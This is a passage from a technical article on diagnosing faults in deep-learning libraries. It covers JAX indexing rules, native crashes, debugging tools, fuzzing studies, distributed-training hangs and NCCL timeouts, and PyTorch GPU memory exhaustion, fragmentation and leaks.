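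JAX is designed to avoid both the crash and the read of unrelated memory. *The Sharp Bits*, its guide to potentially surprising behaviour, explains that raising an error from code on a GPU or similar device can be difficult or impossible. For reads, JAX instead moves an out-of-range index to the nearest valid position. Reading position 11 of a 10-element array returns the last element, and our lookup would return row 9. JAX skips out-of-range writes.

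These two rules conflict during training. To compute gradients, JAX turns each read into a write that adds the gradient at the same index. The forward pass would read row 9 in place of row 11, but the backward pass would skip the write to row 11. Row 9 would therefore affect the loss without receiving the corresponding gradient. JAX recommends treating out-of-range indexing as undefined behaviour, so programs should not rely on any particular result.

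The rule for reads also applies to slices. JAX's source code describes a "clip" mode that shifts the requested window until all of it is in range. If a program requests three elements starting at position 8 of a 10-element array, it gets positions 7, 8 and 9, so the two valid elements also end up in the wrong places. A "fill" mode can return NaN instead, which makes the mistake much easier to notice.

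JAX documents this behavior, so returning the wrong row for an out-of-range index is not a fault in the library. The user's mistake still has the same symptom as a silent fault, and a program that stops with an `IndexError` in NumPy may run to the end in JAX.

### Common causes in libraries

A missing argument check is often enough to cause a native crash. Even a very simple check can be missing, as when TensorFlow lacked one for a convolution with a filter size of zero. Very large sizes are another problem, because compiled code often counts elements with 32-bit integers, and signed ones can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If multiplying the sizes gives a larger number, the result can wrap around to a negative one, and the code may then allocate too little memory or start the wrong number of threads.

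Binary incompatibility can also make two packages crash when used together, even if each is correct on its own. Compiled code finds each field of a data structure at a fixed distance from the start. If an extension reads an array's length from byte 16, but a newer version of the array library stores it at byte 24, the extension gets some other value and may use it as a length or an address. NumPy changed its binary interface in version 2.0 and warns users that modules compiled for version 1 may crash.

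Sometimes the mismatch stops the program earlier, when Python tries to load the compiled library, and the user gets an `ImportError`. Chen and colleagues include a related fault in MXNet, whose developers had to change how it loaded its compiled library on Windows with Python 3.8 or later. A crash that starts right after an upgrade, in code that nobody has changed, is a good reason to suspect incompatibility. Reinstalling the packages in a fresh environment is an easy way to test for this.

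Code can also use memory after freeing it. Python releases a tensor when no variable refers to it, but a GPU stream may still have queued work that reads it. PyTorch's `record_stream` function keeps the memory reserved until that work has finished. If a program or library omits this call, PyTorch may give the memory to a new tensor, and the old operation then reads the new tensor's values. The address is still valid, so the likely symptom is a wrong number. On a CPU, the allocator may have returned the memory to the operating system, in which case the read causes a segmentation fault.

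Faults that depend on timing can be intermittent. Chen and colleagues describe one in TensorFlow's record of allocated memory, which several threads could change at the same time. The developers fixed it by adding a lock.

### Tools for finding the cause

The easiest tool to try for an abort or segmentation fault is *faulthandler*, a module included with Python. The user enables it by starting the program with `python -X faulthandler` or setting the environment variable `PYTHONFAULTHANDLER`. If the process receives one of five signals, including those for aborts and segmentation faults, the module prints the Python calls in progress before the process ends. Python's documentation gives the example of a program that tries to read text from address 0. The module adds the file, function and line number to the output, which would otherwise be only "Segmentation fault".

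The traceback from Python's faulthandler module is shorter than a normal one and lists the most recent call first. Since Python 3.14 it can also include calls in compiled code. It goes to the terminal by default, so notebook users may prefer to send it to a log file. The traceback shows which Python line was running when the program crashed, but if the program corrupted its memory earlier, the fault may be elsewhere.

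A core dump is a file containing the process's memory at the moment of the crash. A developer can open it in a debugger such as gdb to examine the compiled code's variables. Ubuntu's list of signals gives a core dump as the default action for both aborts and segmentation faults, but not for signal 9. Many systems turn core dumps off or limit their size, so a user may have to run `ulimit -c unlimited` first.

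GPUs can also produce core dumps. If the user sets `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION=1`, CUDA saves the GPU's state when an exception occurs, and NVIDIA's debugger can show which kernel failed, in which thread and at which instruction. This is especially useful for rare errors, because the program doesn't have to wait after every kernel. But the GPU may execute more instructions before it detects a bad read, so some values in the dump can be more recent than the read itself.

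Sanitizers check memory accesses while the program runs and can detect an invalid one that would not have caused a crash. NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer does this for GPU code. When checking PyTorch programs, it also helps to set `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING=1`, because PyTorch normally obtains large blocks of GPU memory and divides them among tensors itself, so a read that runs from one tensor into the next can look valid to the sanitizer.

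PyTorch has its own sanitizer for a different problem, in which two streams use the same tensor without proper synchronization. Setting `TORCH_CUDA_SANITIZER=1` turns it on. PyTorch's example report shows the operator, stream and line of Python for an access that may conflict with an earlier one.

These tools can miss memory errors. In *Compute-sanitizer not catching cudaErrorIllegalAddress*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer describes an illegal memory access that occurred only in the fast release version of a program. The error disappeared when the program waited after each kernel. It still occurred under compute-sanitizer, but the tool did not catch it. A sanitizer run that reports no errors is therefore weak evidence against a memory fault that depends on timing.

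### Fuzzing and security

Researchers look for unreported crashes by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, concentrated on memory errors in GPU kernels. Random arguments would mostly fail the library's checks before they reached a kernel, so the researchers wrote down 45 rules for valid arguments. For a convolution with padding P, step S and a filter of K elements spaced D apart, one of these rules fixes the output size:

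output size = 1 + (input size − 1 − D(K − 1) + 2P) / S

A filter of five adjacent elements that moves one position at a time over an input of size 128, with padding 1, gives an output of size 126. A solver finds values that satisfy the rules, and the tool excludes values it has already used, which pushes the search towards unusual combinations. Each test runs under compute-sanitizer.

The tool found 13 new bugs: seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle, another deep-learning framework. Seven of the 13 involved invalid memory accesses. Five of those seven caused no exception or crash, so only the sanitizer revealed them.

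One of these five was in a PyTorch pooling operator, which averages neighbouring values. In the paper's example, the requested output is 1×67,108,607 for each of 40 channels, or about 2.68 billion elements. That is more than a signed 32-bit integer can count, although the researchers describe the cause only as flawed boundary checks. Few users would request such an output. The researchers tested PyTorch 2.3.1, which was already old when the paper appeared, so the results may not describe current releases well.

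Another tool, Centaur, tests both PyTorch and TensorFlow. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) reports 26 bugs that Centaur found, of which developers have confirmed 18. Seven killed the process with a signal and left no useful log. One TensorFlow test, for example, ended in a floating-point exception.

Such crashes matter more when untrusted users can choose the input. A researcher who passes an absurd size to an operator stops only their own program, but if an online service lets users influence token indices or image sizes, one bad request could stop the process for everyone, and a GPU error would force a restart. An out-of-range read could be worse than a crash because it might return memory containing another user's data.

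Out-of-range writes may be even more serious. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that GPUs don't enforce the usual rule that memory can be writable or executable but not both. An attacker who controlled a bad write might be able to change a kernel's instructions, or overwrite a function's return address to redirect the program. The researchers cite earlier work on such attacks but don't demonstrate one with their own 13 bugs.

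*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* reports 79 bugs, 12 of which have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. An entry doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the fault, and the risk depends on whether the program passes untrusted input to the affected operator.

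## Hangs

A hung program stops making progress, and often the only sign is that the next line of output never appears. A slow program looks the same for a while. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually finish, so no test can distinguish hung programs from slow ones in every case.

A developer can sometimes prove that a program has hung. If a debugger shows two threads each waiting for a lock that the other holds, neither will continue. Automatic monitors rarely have this information, so they limit either how long an operation may take or how long a progress signal, such as the number of completed training steps, may stay unchanged. The progress signal has to come from the work itself, because a background thread that prints "alive" every minute can keep printing while the main thread is stuck.

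### Choosing a time limit

PyTorch jobs on NVIDIA GPUs usually communicate through NCCL, NVIDIA's library of collective operations. An incorrectly used collective can wait forever, so PyTorch runs a watchdog thread that checks whether each collective finishes in time. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), last updated in June 2026, gives default limits of 10 minutes for NCCL and 30 minutes for other communication libraries. When the NCCL limit expires, PyTorch ends the process because later GPU operations might otherwise run on corrupted data.

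The NCCL limit used to be 30 minutes as well. PyTorch's *Change ProcessGroupNCCL default timeout to 10 min (#110947)* lowered it to save cluster time during hangs. If 1,000 GPUs sit idle until the limit expires, each hang wastes:

- 1,000 × 10/60 ≈ 167 GPU-hours with a 10-minute limit.
- 1,000 × 30/60 = 500 GPU-hours with a 30-minute limit.

The shorter limit saves 333 GPU-hours per hang, but it may kill a healthy job, which then loses the work since its last checkpoint and the time needed to restart. If these losses total 40 minutes, each false alarm wastes 667 GPU-hours. The shorter limit is then worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra false alarm for every two hangs.

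Some healthy jobs exceed the timeout every time. In the forum thread *How to set longer timeout for DDP training?*, a user evaluated the model on rank 0 alone, which took about 40 minutes, while the other ranks waited. The limit was 30 minutes, so the job crashed at every evaluation. Restarting doesn't fix this, and the user had to raise the limit. inclusionAI's *fix timeout for NCCL* raised it from 30 minutes to two hours in AReaL, a reinforcement-learning system, because generating text with a large model could take more than an hour. With a two-hour limit, a real hang on 1,000 GPUs would waste 2,000 GPU-hours.

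The watchdog only covers collectives. A program on a single GPU has no such limit by default and can hang until someone notices.

### What the user sees

At first the user sees no new output. Pressing Ctrl+C may have no effect if the program is hung in compiled code, because Python responds to it only when that code returns.

During a hang, GPUs that are waiting for another rank can show 100% utilisation although they compute nothing. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool reports the share of time during which at least one kernel was running, and a waiting collective counts as a running kernel. If one GPU shows 0% while the rest show 100%, its rank may be the one that never joined the collective.

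A hang in a distributed job eventually leads to a timeout error. PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, an article on these errors, reproduces a typical message. The message gives the type of collective (a sum across ranks), its sequence number (12345), the number of elements (one) and the time it ran (600,029 milliseconds, just over the limit). It doesn't give the line of Python that started the collective, and neither does the call stack below it, which belongs to the watchdog thread.

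The first rank to report a timeout is rarely the one that caused the hang. A rank stuck elsewhere has not started the collective operation, so its watchdog has nothing to time, while the ranks that did start it wait until they time out. The process then ends, and someone who sees only the final message could easily classify the hang as a crash.

### Ranks that disagree about the next collective

Suppose two ranks run this training step:

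```python
loss, grads = compute_gradients(batch)
if loss < 100:                  # skip batches that look corrupt
    dist.all_reduce(grads)      # sum 1,000,000 gradients
dist.all_reduce(loss)           # sum one number for the log
print(loss.item())
```

Rank 0 has a normal batch with a loss of 2. Rank 1 has a corrupt one with a loss of 500.

1. Rank 0 enters the branch and queues the gradient sum, followed by the loss sum.
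2. Rank 1 skips the branch and queues only the loss sum.
3. NCCL matches collectives by their order, without looking at variable names, so it pairs rank 0's gradients with rank 1's loss.
4. Rank 0's GPU waits for numbers that rank 1 never sends, and rank 1 may get stuck too.
5. Rank 0's CPU reaches the `print` line and waits for its GPU.

This program breaks the rule that Cᵢ(p) = Cᵢ(q) for every i and every pair of ranks p and q, where Cᵢ(p) is the i-th collective that rank p runs in a group. Here C₁(0) is the gradient sum and C₁(1) is the loss sum. To fix this, rank 1 could join the gradient sum with zeros, or the ranks could agree on whether to skip the batch before either enters the branch.

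If `grads` held only one number, the sizes would match and the first pair of collectives would finish. Rank 0 would get a gradient with rank 1's loss added to it. Rank 0's second collective would pair with rank 1's first collective of the next step. Training could continue with wrong numbers and hang much later, perhaps only at the end, when rank 0 has one collective left over. The collective in the timeout message may therefore be unrelated to the original mistake.

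The mistake in this example is in the user's code. PyTorch describes several similar cases at Meta, in which one rank ran out of data early and left the training loop, or an exception handler hid an error on one rank and let that rank continue. In another job, a faulty condition made some ranks skip a collective that combined accuracy figures.

Library code can also break the rule. `torch.compile` may produce different code on different ranks if the model's behaviour depends on the data, and the compiled programs may then contain different collectives. In their study of distributed frameworks, Yu, Niu and colleagues report a Colossal-AI bug in which configuration parameters interfered with coordination between machines, leaving the program stuck in initialisation indefinitely.

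Ranks that call the right collectives in the right order can still hang if their arguments are inconsistent. In an all-to-all exchange, each rank sends a piece of its data to every other rank. If rank 0 is set to receive 100 numbers from rank 1, but rank 1 sends only 80, rank 0 waits for the other 20. PyTorch can't check for this mismatch in advance.

### Deadlocked data-loading workers

PyTorch's `DataLoader` can use several worker processes to read and prepare data while the GPU trains the model. On Linux, programs have traditionally created these workers by forking, which copies the parent process's memory. But only the thread that called `fork` exists in the new process.

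This can cause a hang if another thread holds a lock at that moment. Suppose a background thread is writing to a log and has locked the log file so that no other thread can write to it. The new worker inherits the lock in its locked state, but not the thread that would have released it. When the worker tries to write to the log, it waits forever, and the main process waits forever for the worker's batch.

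Such a hang can be rare and hard to reproduce. For example, the background thread might hold the lock 1% of the time, and a program might create eight workers in each of ten passes through the data. If the forks are treated as independent, the chance that at least one worker inherits a locked lock is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. The program then hangs only if such a worker needs the lock.

`DataLoader` can detect a worker that has died and raise an exception, but this check misses a deadlocked worker because it is still alive. The `timeout` setting, which limits the wait for a batch, is off by default. Setting `num_workers=0` loads the data in the main process, so if the hang disappears, the workers are a likely cause. Starting each worker in a fresh process avoids inherited locks. Python 3.14 made `forkserver` the default start method on Linux. It is safer because it forks workers from a separate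 process that normally has only one thread.

In a distributed job, a deadlocked worker can look like a communication problem. The AI Engineer's *Why Your Multi-GPU Training Job Keeps Dying* describes how the worker deadlocks, its rank never starts the next collective, and the other ranks time out.

### Deadlocks between threads

Threads can deadlock even without a fork. Python has a global lock that normally lets only one thread run Python code at a time, and compiled libraries have locks of their own. If thread A holds the Python lock while waiting for a library's lock, and thread B holds the library's lock while waiting for the Python lock to call a Python function, neither can continue. The usual fix is for the compiled code to release the Python lock before it waits for anything else.

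Jiang and colleagues describe a hang in Transformers, which converted NumPy arrays with `torch.tensor()`. This function copies the data, and concurrent calls from several threads could deadlock, so a single-threaded test would never trigger the hang.

GPUs can deadlock in a similar way when ranks belong to more than one communication group. Suppose rank 0's GPU starts group A's collective before group B's, and rank 1's GPU starts them in the opposite order. Each GPU may then wait for a collective that is still in the other's queue. This can happen even if both CPUs queued the collectives in the same order, because operations in different streams don't always start in the order they were queued. NCCL 2.26 introduced the `NCCL_LAUNCH_ORDER_IMPLICIT` setting, which makes the GPU follow the order in which the program queued the collectives.

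### Endless loops

Many numerical routines repeat a calculation until the error is small enough. If the error becomes NaN, checking whether it is below, equal to or above the tolerance always gives false. A loop written as `while not error < tolerance` then never ends, whereas one written as `while error >= tolerance` stops at once and may return NaN as the answer. The same fault can therefore cause a hang or a silent wrong result, depending on how the programmer wrote the condition. Limiting the number of repetitions prevents the hang.

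Compilers can also loop forever. An optimiser may apply its rewriting rules until the code stops changing, which never happens if one rule turns `x * 2` into `x + x` and another turns it back. To the user, this looks like a slow compilation. Compilation times can differ between ranks, and if the difference exceeds the watchdog's limit, a healthy job fails.

Generated GPU code can hang at a barrier. A kernel divides its work into blocks, and each block waits at the barrier in a loop, checking a counter until all the others have arrived. If the GPU can't run all the blocks at once, the running ones may wait for blocks that have no room to start. *Weekly Project News*, a newsletter on PyTorch development, reports that some of PyTorch's GPU tests hung after an update to Triton 3.6. Developers suspected a deadlock in such a barrier.

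A program can hang after its work is done. One DeepSpeed bug in Yu, Niu and colleagues' sample mishandled termination signals across machines, which prevented a normal shutdown and left a zombie process.

### Hangs in large training jobs

Hangs make up less than 4% of the reports in issue trackers, but they seem to be much more common in large training jobs. *CCL-D* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 91 interruptions over three months on a cluster of about 1,000 GPUs. Slow or hung communication caused 32 of them (35.2%). These took 70 hours to diagnose, about 2.2 hours each, compared with about 50 minutes for each of the others. Over a full year, hangs made up 62.1% of the slow-or-hung cases. If the same proportion applied to the three months, about 20 of the 91 interruptions were hangs.

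Gu and colleagues found causes similar to those at Meta. In their data, ranks ran inconsistent operations in 58.9% of hangs, some ranks never entered the collective in 11.8%, and hardware or driver failures caused 29.3%. At Meta, CPU-side problems, such as stalls and diverging code, caused more than 60% of watchdog timeouts in each of four training systems, and network and hardware problems caused 20–30%. Almost all of Meta's timeouts involved ranks that were out of step, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

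Neither source separates faults in libraries from mistakes in users' training code, so library faults may explain only a small part of these hangs. Many hangs with other causes would never reach a library's issue tracker, which helps explain why hangs make up a low share of the issues there.

Hangs can occur during training and during inference, when a trained model produces output. Yu, Niu and colleagues found them only during training. Training gives a program more opportunities to hang, since it usually involves data-loading workers, checkpoints and a gradient sum at every step. But their sample contained very few hangs, and they left out reports that didn't make the phase clear. Ma and colleagues, who studied other issues from the same three frameworks, mention communication stalls during inference on several devices. Liu and colleagues' sample from LLM inference engines contains 35 hangs.

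### Finding the rank at fault

The simplest way to diagnose a hang in distributed training is to look at what every rank is doing. The tool py-spy prints a running process's Python call stack without changing the program. If seven ranks are waiting at `loss.item()` and the eighth is waiting for data, the eighth is the one to investigate. Its data-loading workers need their own stack dumps, because the main process's stack shows only that it is waiting for them. A second dump a minute later helps distinguish a stuck rank from a slow one. Python's faulthandler module can also print the stack at regular intervals, which is useful when the user can't log in to the machines.

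Stack dumps are harder to interpret when the GPU is involved, because the CPU may be waiting at a point many lines after the collective that got stuck. Compiled code adds further layers to the stack. In the thread *Tracing PyTorch compiled code*, a user deliberately put an endless loop into one of two ranks and used py-spy on the other. They found a complex stack of wrappers and compiler functions instead of an obvious collective.

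PyTorch's Flight Recorder keeps a list of recent collectives on each rank. For each one it stores the type, data type, size, sequence number and the call stack that started it. It also stores whether the CPU has scheduled the collective, and whether the GPU has started or completed it. According to PyTorch (2025), users turn on the automatic dump by setting `TORCH_NCCL_DUMP_ON_TIMEOUT=1` and giving `TORCH_NCCL_TRACE_BUFFER_SIZE` a value above zero. A tool called `fr_trace` then lines up the lists from all ranks. For the two-rank example, they might look like this:

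| Sequence number | Rank 0 | Rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 811 | Sum of 1,000,000 numbers, called inside the `if` branch, started | Sum of 1 number, called after the branch, started |
| 812 | Sum of 1 number, called after the branch, scheduled | Missing |

The sizes differ at number 811 and the call stacks point to different lines, so the ranks must have taken different paths. The size difference alone could also have meant that one rank passed the wrong tensor. Call stacks also explained a case at Meta in which every rank seemed to be in the same all-to-all exchange. Wrong input sizes had caused some ranks to finish the first of two consecutive exchanges early, and those ranks were waiting in the second.

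If one rank has not started a collective that the others have, its CPU may be stuck or an earlier kernel may have hung. If every rank has started the same collective and none has finished, a network problem is likely.

The recorder needs data from all ranks, including the stuck one, so when a watchdog detects a timeout, PyTorch signals the other ranks over a separate network connection. A log in the thread *Watchdog caught collective operation timeout* shows rank 15 saving its records because of a timeout on rank 6. At Meta, nearly every dump includes all ranks. The watchdog can also get stuck in a call to the GPU, so another thread can monitor it and abort the process if it stops responding. PyTorch (2026) announced in September that the recorder now works with any communication library, not just NCCL.

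For debugging, a program can also call `monitored_barrier` before a collective suspected of hanging. If a rank doesn't reach the barrier in time, the call raises an error that identifies the rank. This works only with Gloo, a communication library mainly for CPUs, and it slows the program down.

Diagnosing a hang can waste more GPU time than waiting for the timeout. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that locating a faulty machine by hand took more than half an hour on average, and sometimes days. Keeping 1,000 GPUs reserved for that half hour would waste another 500 GPU-hours.

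Several recent systems automate the search. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes one that collects records from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds. When a job hangs, it builds a graph of which collectives are waiting for which others, then a second graph of the GPUs within each of these collectives. This shows whether a GPU failed to join or joined and then made no progress. Gu and colleagues' system also counts the individual send and receive operations inside each collective, so it can find a difference between ranks even when they have called the same collectives. During a year on a 4,000-GPU cluster, it located the affected ranks within six minutes.

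SCOUT runs a separate CPU process beside each rank. Just before a collective, each rank records its training step and a short description of the operation. If progress stops for too long, the CPU processes compare these records among ranks that should be doing the same work. If a minority differs, SCOUT attributes the hang to software and recommends a restart on the same machines, but if all the records match, it recommends hardware checks. SCOUT passed all 150 tests with artificial hangs and input delays, though Wang used at most 16 GPUs. It also needs a majority, so it couldn't identify the faulty rank in the two-rank example.

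## Memory exhaustion and slowdowns

A program that runs out of GPU memory usually produces a detailed error message, while one that runs out of the machine's main memory often produces none.

### Failed GPU allocations

When PyTorch can't get enough GPU memory for a new tensor, it raises an `OutOfMemoryError`. PyTorch's *Understanding GPU Memory 1* (2023) gives an example in which a program requested 512 MiB on a GPU with 79.32 GiB in total, of which only 401.56 MiB was free. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

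The message may also show where the memory went. In an example from Hugging Face's *Visualize and understand GPU memory in PyTorch* (2024), a request for 20 MiB failed on a GPU with 7.93 GiB. Tensors occupied 6.00 GiB and 14.88 MiB was free, which leaves about 1.9 GiB unexplained. CUDA needs some memory for each process, and other libraries or programs on the same GPU may use more. A common cause is an old notebook that is still running.

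A failed allocation, unlike an illegal memory access, leaves the GPU usable, so a program can catch the exception and retry with a smaller batch. But Python keeps the failed functions' variables alive while it handles the exception (zdevito, 2022, *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator*), so the program should leave the `except` block before it retries. Otherwise, the old tensors will still take up memory.

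According to PyTorch, running out of memory on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, can abort the whole process instead of raising an exception. Users can set a limit, such as 95% of the GPU's memory, and have PyTorch reject any allocation that would exceed it. An inference server can then refuse one request and keep serving the others.

### Processes killed by the operating system

Linux usually lets programs reserve more main memory than the machine has, and it assigns physical memory only when a program first writes to it. The request therefore succeeds, and the shortage appears later, during an ordinary write that can't return an error. If no memory is left, Linux picks a process, often the largest, and kills it with signal 9. A process can't catch this signal, so neither Python nor faulthandler prints a traceback. The terminal may show only "Killed", and the exit code is 137.

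A program can run out of memory on a machine with plenty free if it runs in a container with its own limit. Some jobs run out only when they use several GPUs. If each of eight ranks loads a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights into main memory before moving it to its GPU, the eight copies take 112 GB, compared with 14 GB for one. A script that works on one GPU may therefore fail on eight.

Exit code 137 can mean that Linux killed a process with signal 9 because memory ran out, but a job scheduler or an administrator can also send that signal. The system log, which `dmesg` prints, normally records any process that Linux killed for lack of memory. Ma and colleagues classify 5.0% of their training-stage issues as "unexpected termination", a class that includes processes stopped for using too many resources.

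### Reserved memory and memory in use

Returning GPU memory to CUDA can be slow because it may block the program until all queued work on all GPUs has finished, according to *PyTorch* (2019), the paper that describes the library's design. PyTorch therefore caches memory that tensors no longer need and reuses it for later tensors. *GMLake* (2024) reports that, without this cache, throughput was 9.7 times lower when training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on four GPUs.

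The part of PyTorch that manages the cache is its caching allocator. As of August 2022, it handled a request in these steps, according to zdevito:

1. Round the size up to a multiple of 512 bytes.
2. Find the smallest free block in the cache that is large enough and belongs to the same stream.
3. If that block is much too large, split it and keep the remainder for other tensors.
4. If no block fits, request a new segment from CUDA. This is 2 MB for tensors under 1 MB, 20 MB for tensors under 10 MB, and roughly the tensor's own size for larger ones.
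5. If CUDA has too little memory left, return every completely unused segment to it and ask again.
6. If that also fails, raise the out-of-memory exception.

Different tools report different amounts of memory because of the cache. `memory_allocated()` counts only the memory that tensors occupy, while `memory_reserved()` also includes the cache. If a program creates a 10 GB tensor and deletes it, allocated memory returns to its old level but reserved memory stays 10 GB higher. NVIDIA's `nvidia-smi` tool shows the cached memory as used, so users can easily mistake it for a leak.

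Calling `empty_cache()` lowers the memory reading because it releases unused cached memory for other programs to use. It usually doesn't help PyTorch itself, which could have reused that memory anyway.

### Fragmentation

Memory is fragmented when enough is free in total for a new tensor but no single free piece is large enough to hold it. Suppose a program deletes a 1,000 MB tensor, and PyTorch divides its block among five new tensors of 200 MB each. The program then deletes the second and fourth. This frees 400 MB, but in two separate gaps, so a 300 MB tensor doesn't fit. PyTorch can't move the remaining tensors, and it can't return the segment to CUDA while they are in it. If the rest of the GPU's memory is full, the program runs out of memory when it tries to allocate the 300 MB tensor.

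Small changes in batch size can cause fragmentation. With a batch of 10 examples, a layer might need one tensor of 100 MB and one of 400 MB. A batch of 9 fits into the same blocks, but a batch of 11 needs 110 MB and 440 MB. The smaller tensor can go into an old 400 MB block, leaving a gap that is hard to reuse, while the larger one needs a new segment. According to PyTorch, this might happen more than 50 times in a model with over 50 layers. PyTorch's `expandable_segments` option reduces the problem by letting segments grow, but it is experimental and off by default.

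Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing GPU Memory Fragmentation via Spatio-Temporal Planning for Efficient Large-Scale Model Training*, measured fragmentation as

memory efficiency = allocated memory / reserved memory.

A small GPT-2 model trained on eight GPUs had a memory efficiency of 90%, with 52.1 GB reserved. Recomputation, which saves memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, reduced the memory needed for tensors. But efficiency fell to about 60%, so fragmentation cancelled part of the saving. In the worst of the typical cases tested, PyTorch wasted 43% of the memory.

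Much of this waste is avoidable. One training step of Llama 2 7B makes more than 50,000 allocations above 512 bytes, but in only about 32 sizes, and the pattern repeats at each step. The researchers built an allocator that plans addresses in advance, which reduced fragmentation by 79.2% on average. PyTorch's allocator has to place each tensor without knowing how long it will last, so fragmentation is usually a design limitation, not a fault.

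A large difference between reserved and allocated memory at the time of the failure makes fragmentation likely. In Hugging Face's example, both were 6.00 GiB, so fragmentation within PyTorch's cache can't have been the cause.

### Is the model too large?

A simple calculation can show whether a model should fit in memory. Large models often train in mixed precision, using 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for updating the weights. The usual optimizer, Adam, also stores two moments for each parameter, which are running averages of the gradient and of its square.

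| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 |
| First moment | 4 |
| Second moment | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 7 × 16 = 112 GB, before counting activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass. It can't be trained this way on one 80 GB GPU, and the resulting out-of-memory error is not a software fault. For 70 billion parameters the rule gives 1,120 GB, consistent with Huang and colleagues' figure of more than 1 TB. The memory needed per parameter depends on the setup. For example, storing gradients in 32 bits raises it to 18 bytes per parameter, while using a model without training it requires only the 2 bytes for the weights, plus working memory.

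Adding GPUs helps only if the library divides this memory among them. DeepSpeed's ZeRO method does so in three stages: it divides the optimizer's data first, then also the gradients, and finally the weights too. For 7 billion parameters on eight GPUs, each GPU needs:

- Stage 1: 7 × (2 + 2 + 12/8) = 38.5 GB.
- Stage 2: 7 × (2 + 14/8) = 26.25 GB.
- Stage 3: 7 × 16/8 = 14 GB.

If a stage 3 job uses about 38 GB per GPU before activations, it may not be dividing the gradients and weights at all.

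Ma and colleagues describe a user who ran out of GPU memory while loading a model with 66 billion parameters, using stage 3 on up to 96 GPUs with 80 GB each. Even full training should need only 66 × 16 / 96 = 11 GB per GPU, so the model was not too large. The researchers blame how the job was configured to divide the model during loading. The calculation can show that something is wrong, but not whether the mistake is in the library or in the user's settings.

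Activation memory is harder to predict, but it grows roughly in proportion to the batch size, so it can be estimated from two measurements. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters peaks at 30 GB with a batch of 4 and at 42 GB with a batch of 8. Each example then adds 3 GB, which leaves a fixed part of 30 − 4 × 3 = 18 GB. This is plausible, since the rule predicts 16 GB. A fixed part of 34 GB would suggest that the program is holding everything twice. According to *xMem* (2025), a paper on estimating GPU memory, even minor code changes can affect memory use, and estimates that ignore the caching allocator can be wrong. A small discrepancy is therefore weak evidence of a fault.

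An estimate of this kind can reveal faults such as the leftover tensor copy that Jiang and colleagues found in Transformers, which raised memory use at least 11.1 GB above the expected level. The copy came from `get_state_dict_from_offload`, a function that handles weights moved out of GPU memory. A single unnecessary copy can cause this much excess the first time the function runs, so a fault can exist even if memory use doesn't keep growing.

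### Leaks

A leak occurs when a program keeps memory it will never use again. The usual sign is memory use that rises each time the program repeats the same work.

Tambon and colleagues describe a Keras issue that shows this clearly. A user built a model with a single layer of 100 units and called `evaluate` on the same 100 numbers over and over. With TensorFlow 2, the process occupied 1,508 MB after 3,312 calls. With TensorFlow 1, it stayed at 176 MB. If both versions started at about the same level, each call leaked

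(1,508 − 176) / 3,312 ≈ 0.40 MB.

This matches the 0.4 MB increase that a memory profiler recorded during a single call. The script was written to make 100,000 calls, which would have leaked about 40 GB.

The calls were also much slower, by a factor of 25 according to the issue's title and about ten according to its text. The printed times of 0.090 and 0.0044 seconds give a factor of about 20. The problem disappeared in the next nightly build of TensorFlow, but the issue contains no explanation of the fix.

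Tambon and colleagues classify this as performance degradation, along with three other bugs in their sample of 77. They exclude memory leaks from their study of silent bugs because a leak eventually becomes obvious. But whether a user notices a leak depends on how long the program runs. Someone who called `evaluate` 100 times would have lost only 40 MB of memory and probably noticed nothing.

Some memory growth at the start of training is normal. In PyTorch's example of a correct training program, memory rises after the first step because the optimizer creates its data then, and stays constant afterwards. It is therefore better to compare memory use at the same point in two later steps, such as steps 10 and 1,000.

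### Library leaks and references in user code

PyTorch can free a tensor only when nothing refers to it any more, so user code can cause the same growth as a leak in the library. This loop measures a model's average loss:

```python
losses = []
for batch in validation_data:
    losses.append(compute_loss(model, batch))
```

When a program stores the loss from each batch, PyTorch also keeps the activations used to compute it, in case they are needed for gradients. If a batch has 2 GB of activations and the GPU has 60 GB free, the program runs out of memory at around the 30th batch. Storing `loss.item()` instead keeps only the number, and running the loop under `torch.no_grad()` prevents PyTorch from keeping the activations at all.

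Memory that builds up and then suddenly falls suggests a reference cycle, in which objects refer to each other. Python can't free such objects until its garbage collector runs. The collector ignores how much GPU memory the objects hold, so it may run too late. PyTorch's *Understanding GPU Memory 2* (2023) shows a program in which tensors repeatedly accumulate and disappear together until the program runs out of memory. If calling `gc.collect()` brings memory back down, the likely cause is a cycle, either in the user's code or in a library.

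To test for a library leak, the user can reduce the program to a loop that makes one library call and discards the result. The Keras user did this, and since their loop stored nothing, the growth pointed to the library. It also helps to check which reading rises:

| What rises with each repetition | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Allocated GPU memory | Some code still refers to old tensors |
| Reserved GPU memory only | Fragmentation, often from changing tensor sizes |
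| Total GPU memory, but not PyTorch's reserved memory | Another library or another process |
| Main memory | Python objects, CPU tensors or a leak in compiled code |

For the first case, PyTorch's Memory Snapshot tool records which line of code created each tensor. PyTorch used it on a training program whose second step needed far more memory than its first. The tensors left in memory were gradients that the user's code never cleared. The line that created a tensor may not be at fault, because the tool doesn't show what is keeping the tensor in memory. For the third case, PyTorch recommends comparing its own memory figures with `torch.cuda.device_memory_used()`, which includes memory that other libraries allocated.

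### Shared memory, file handles and disk

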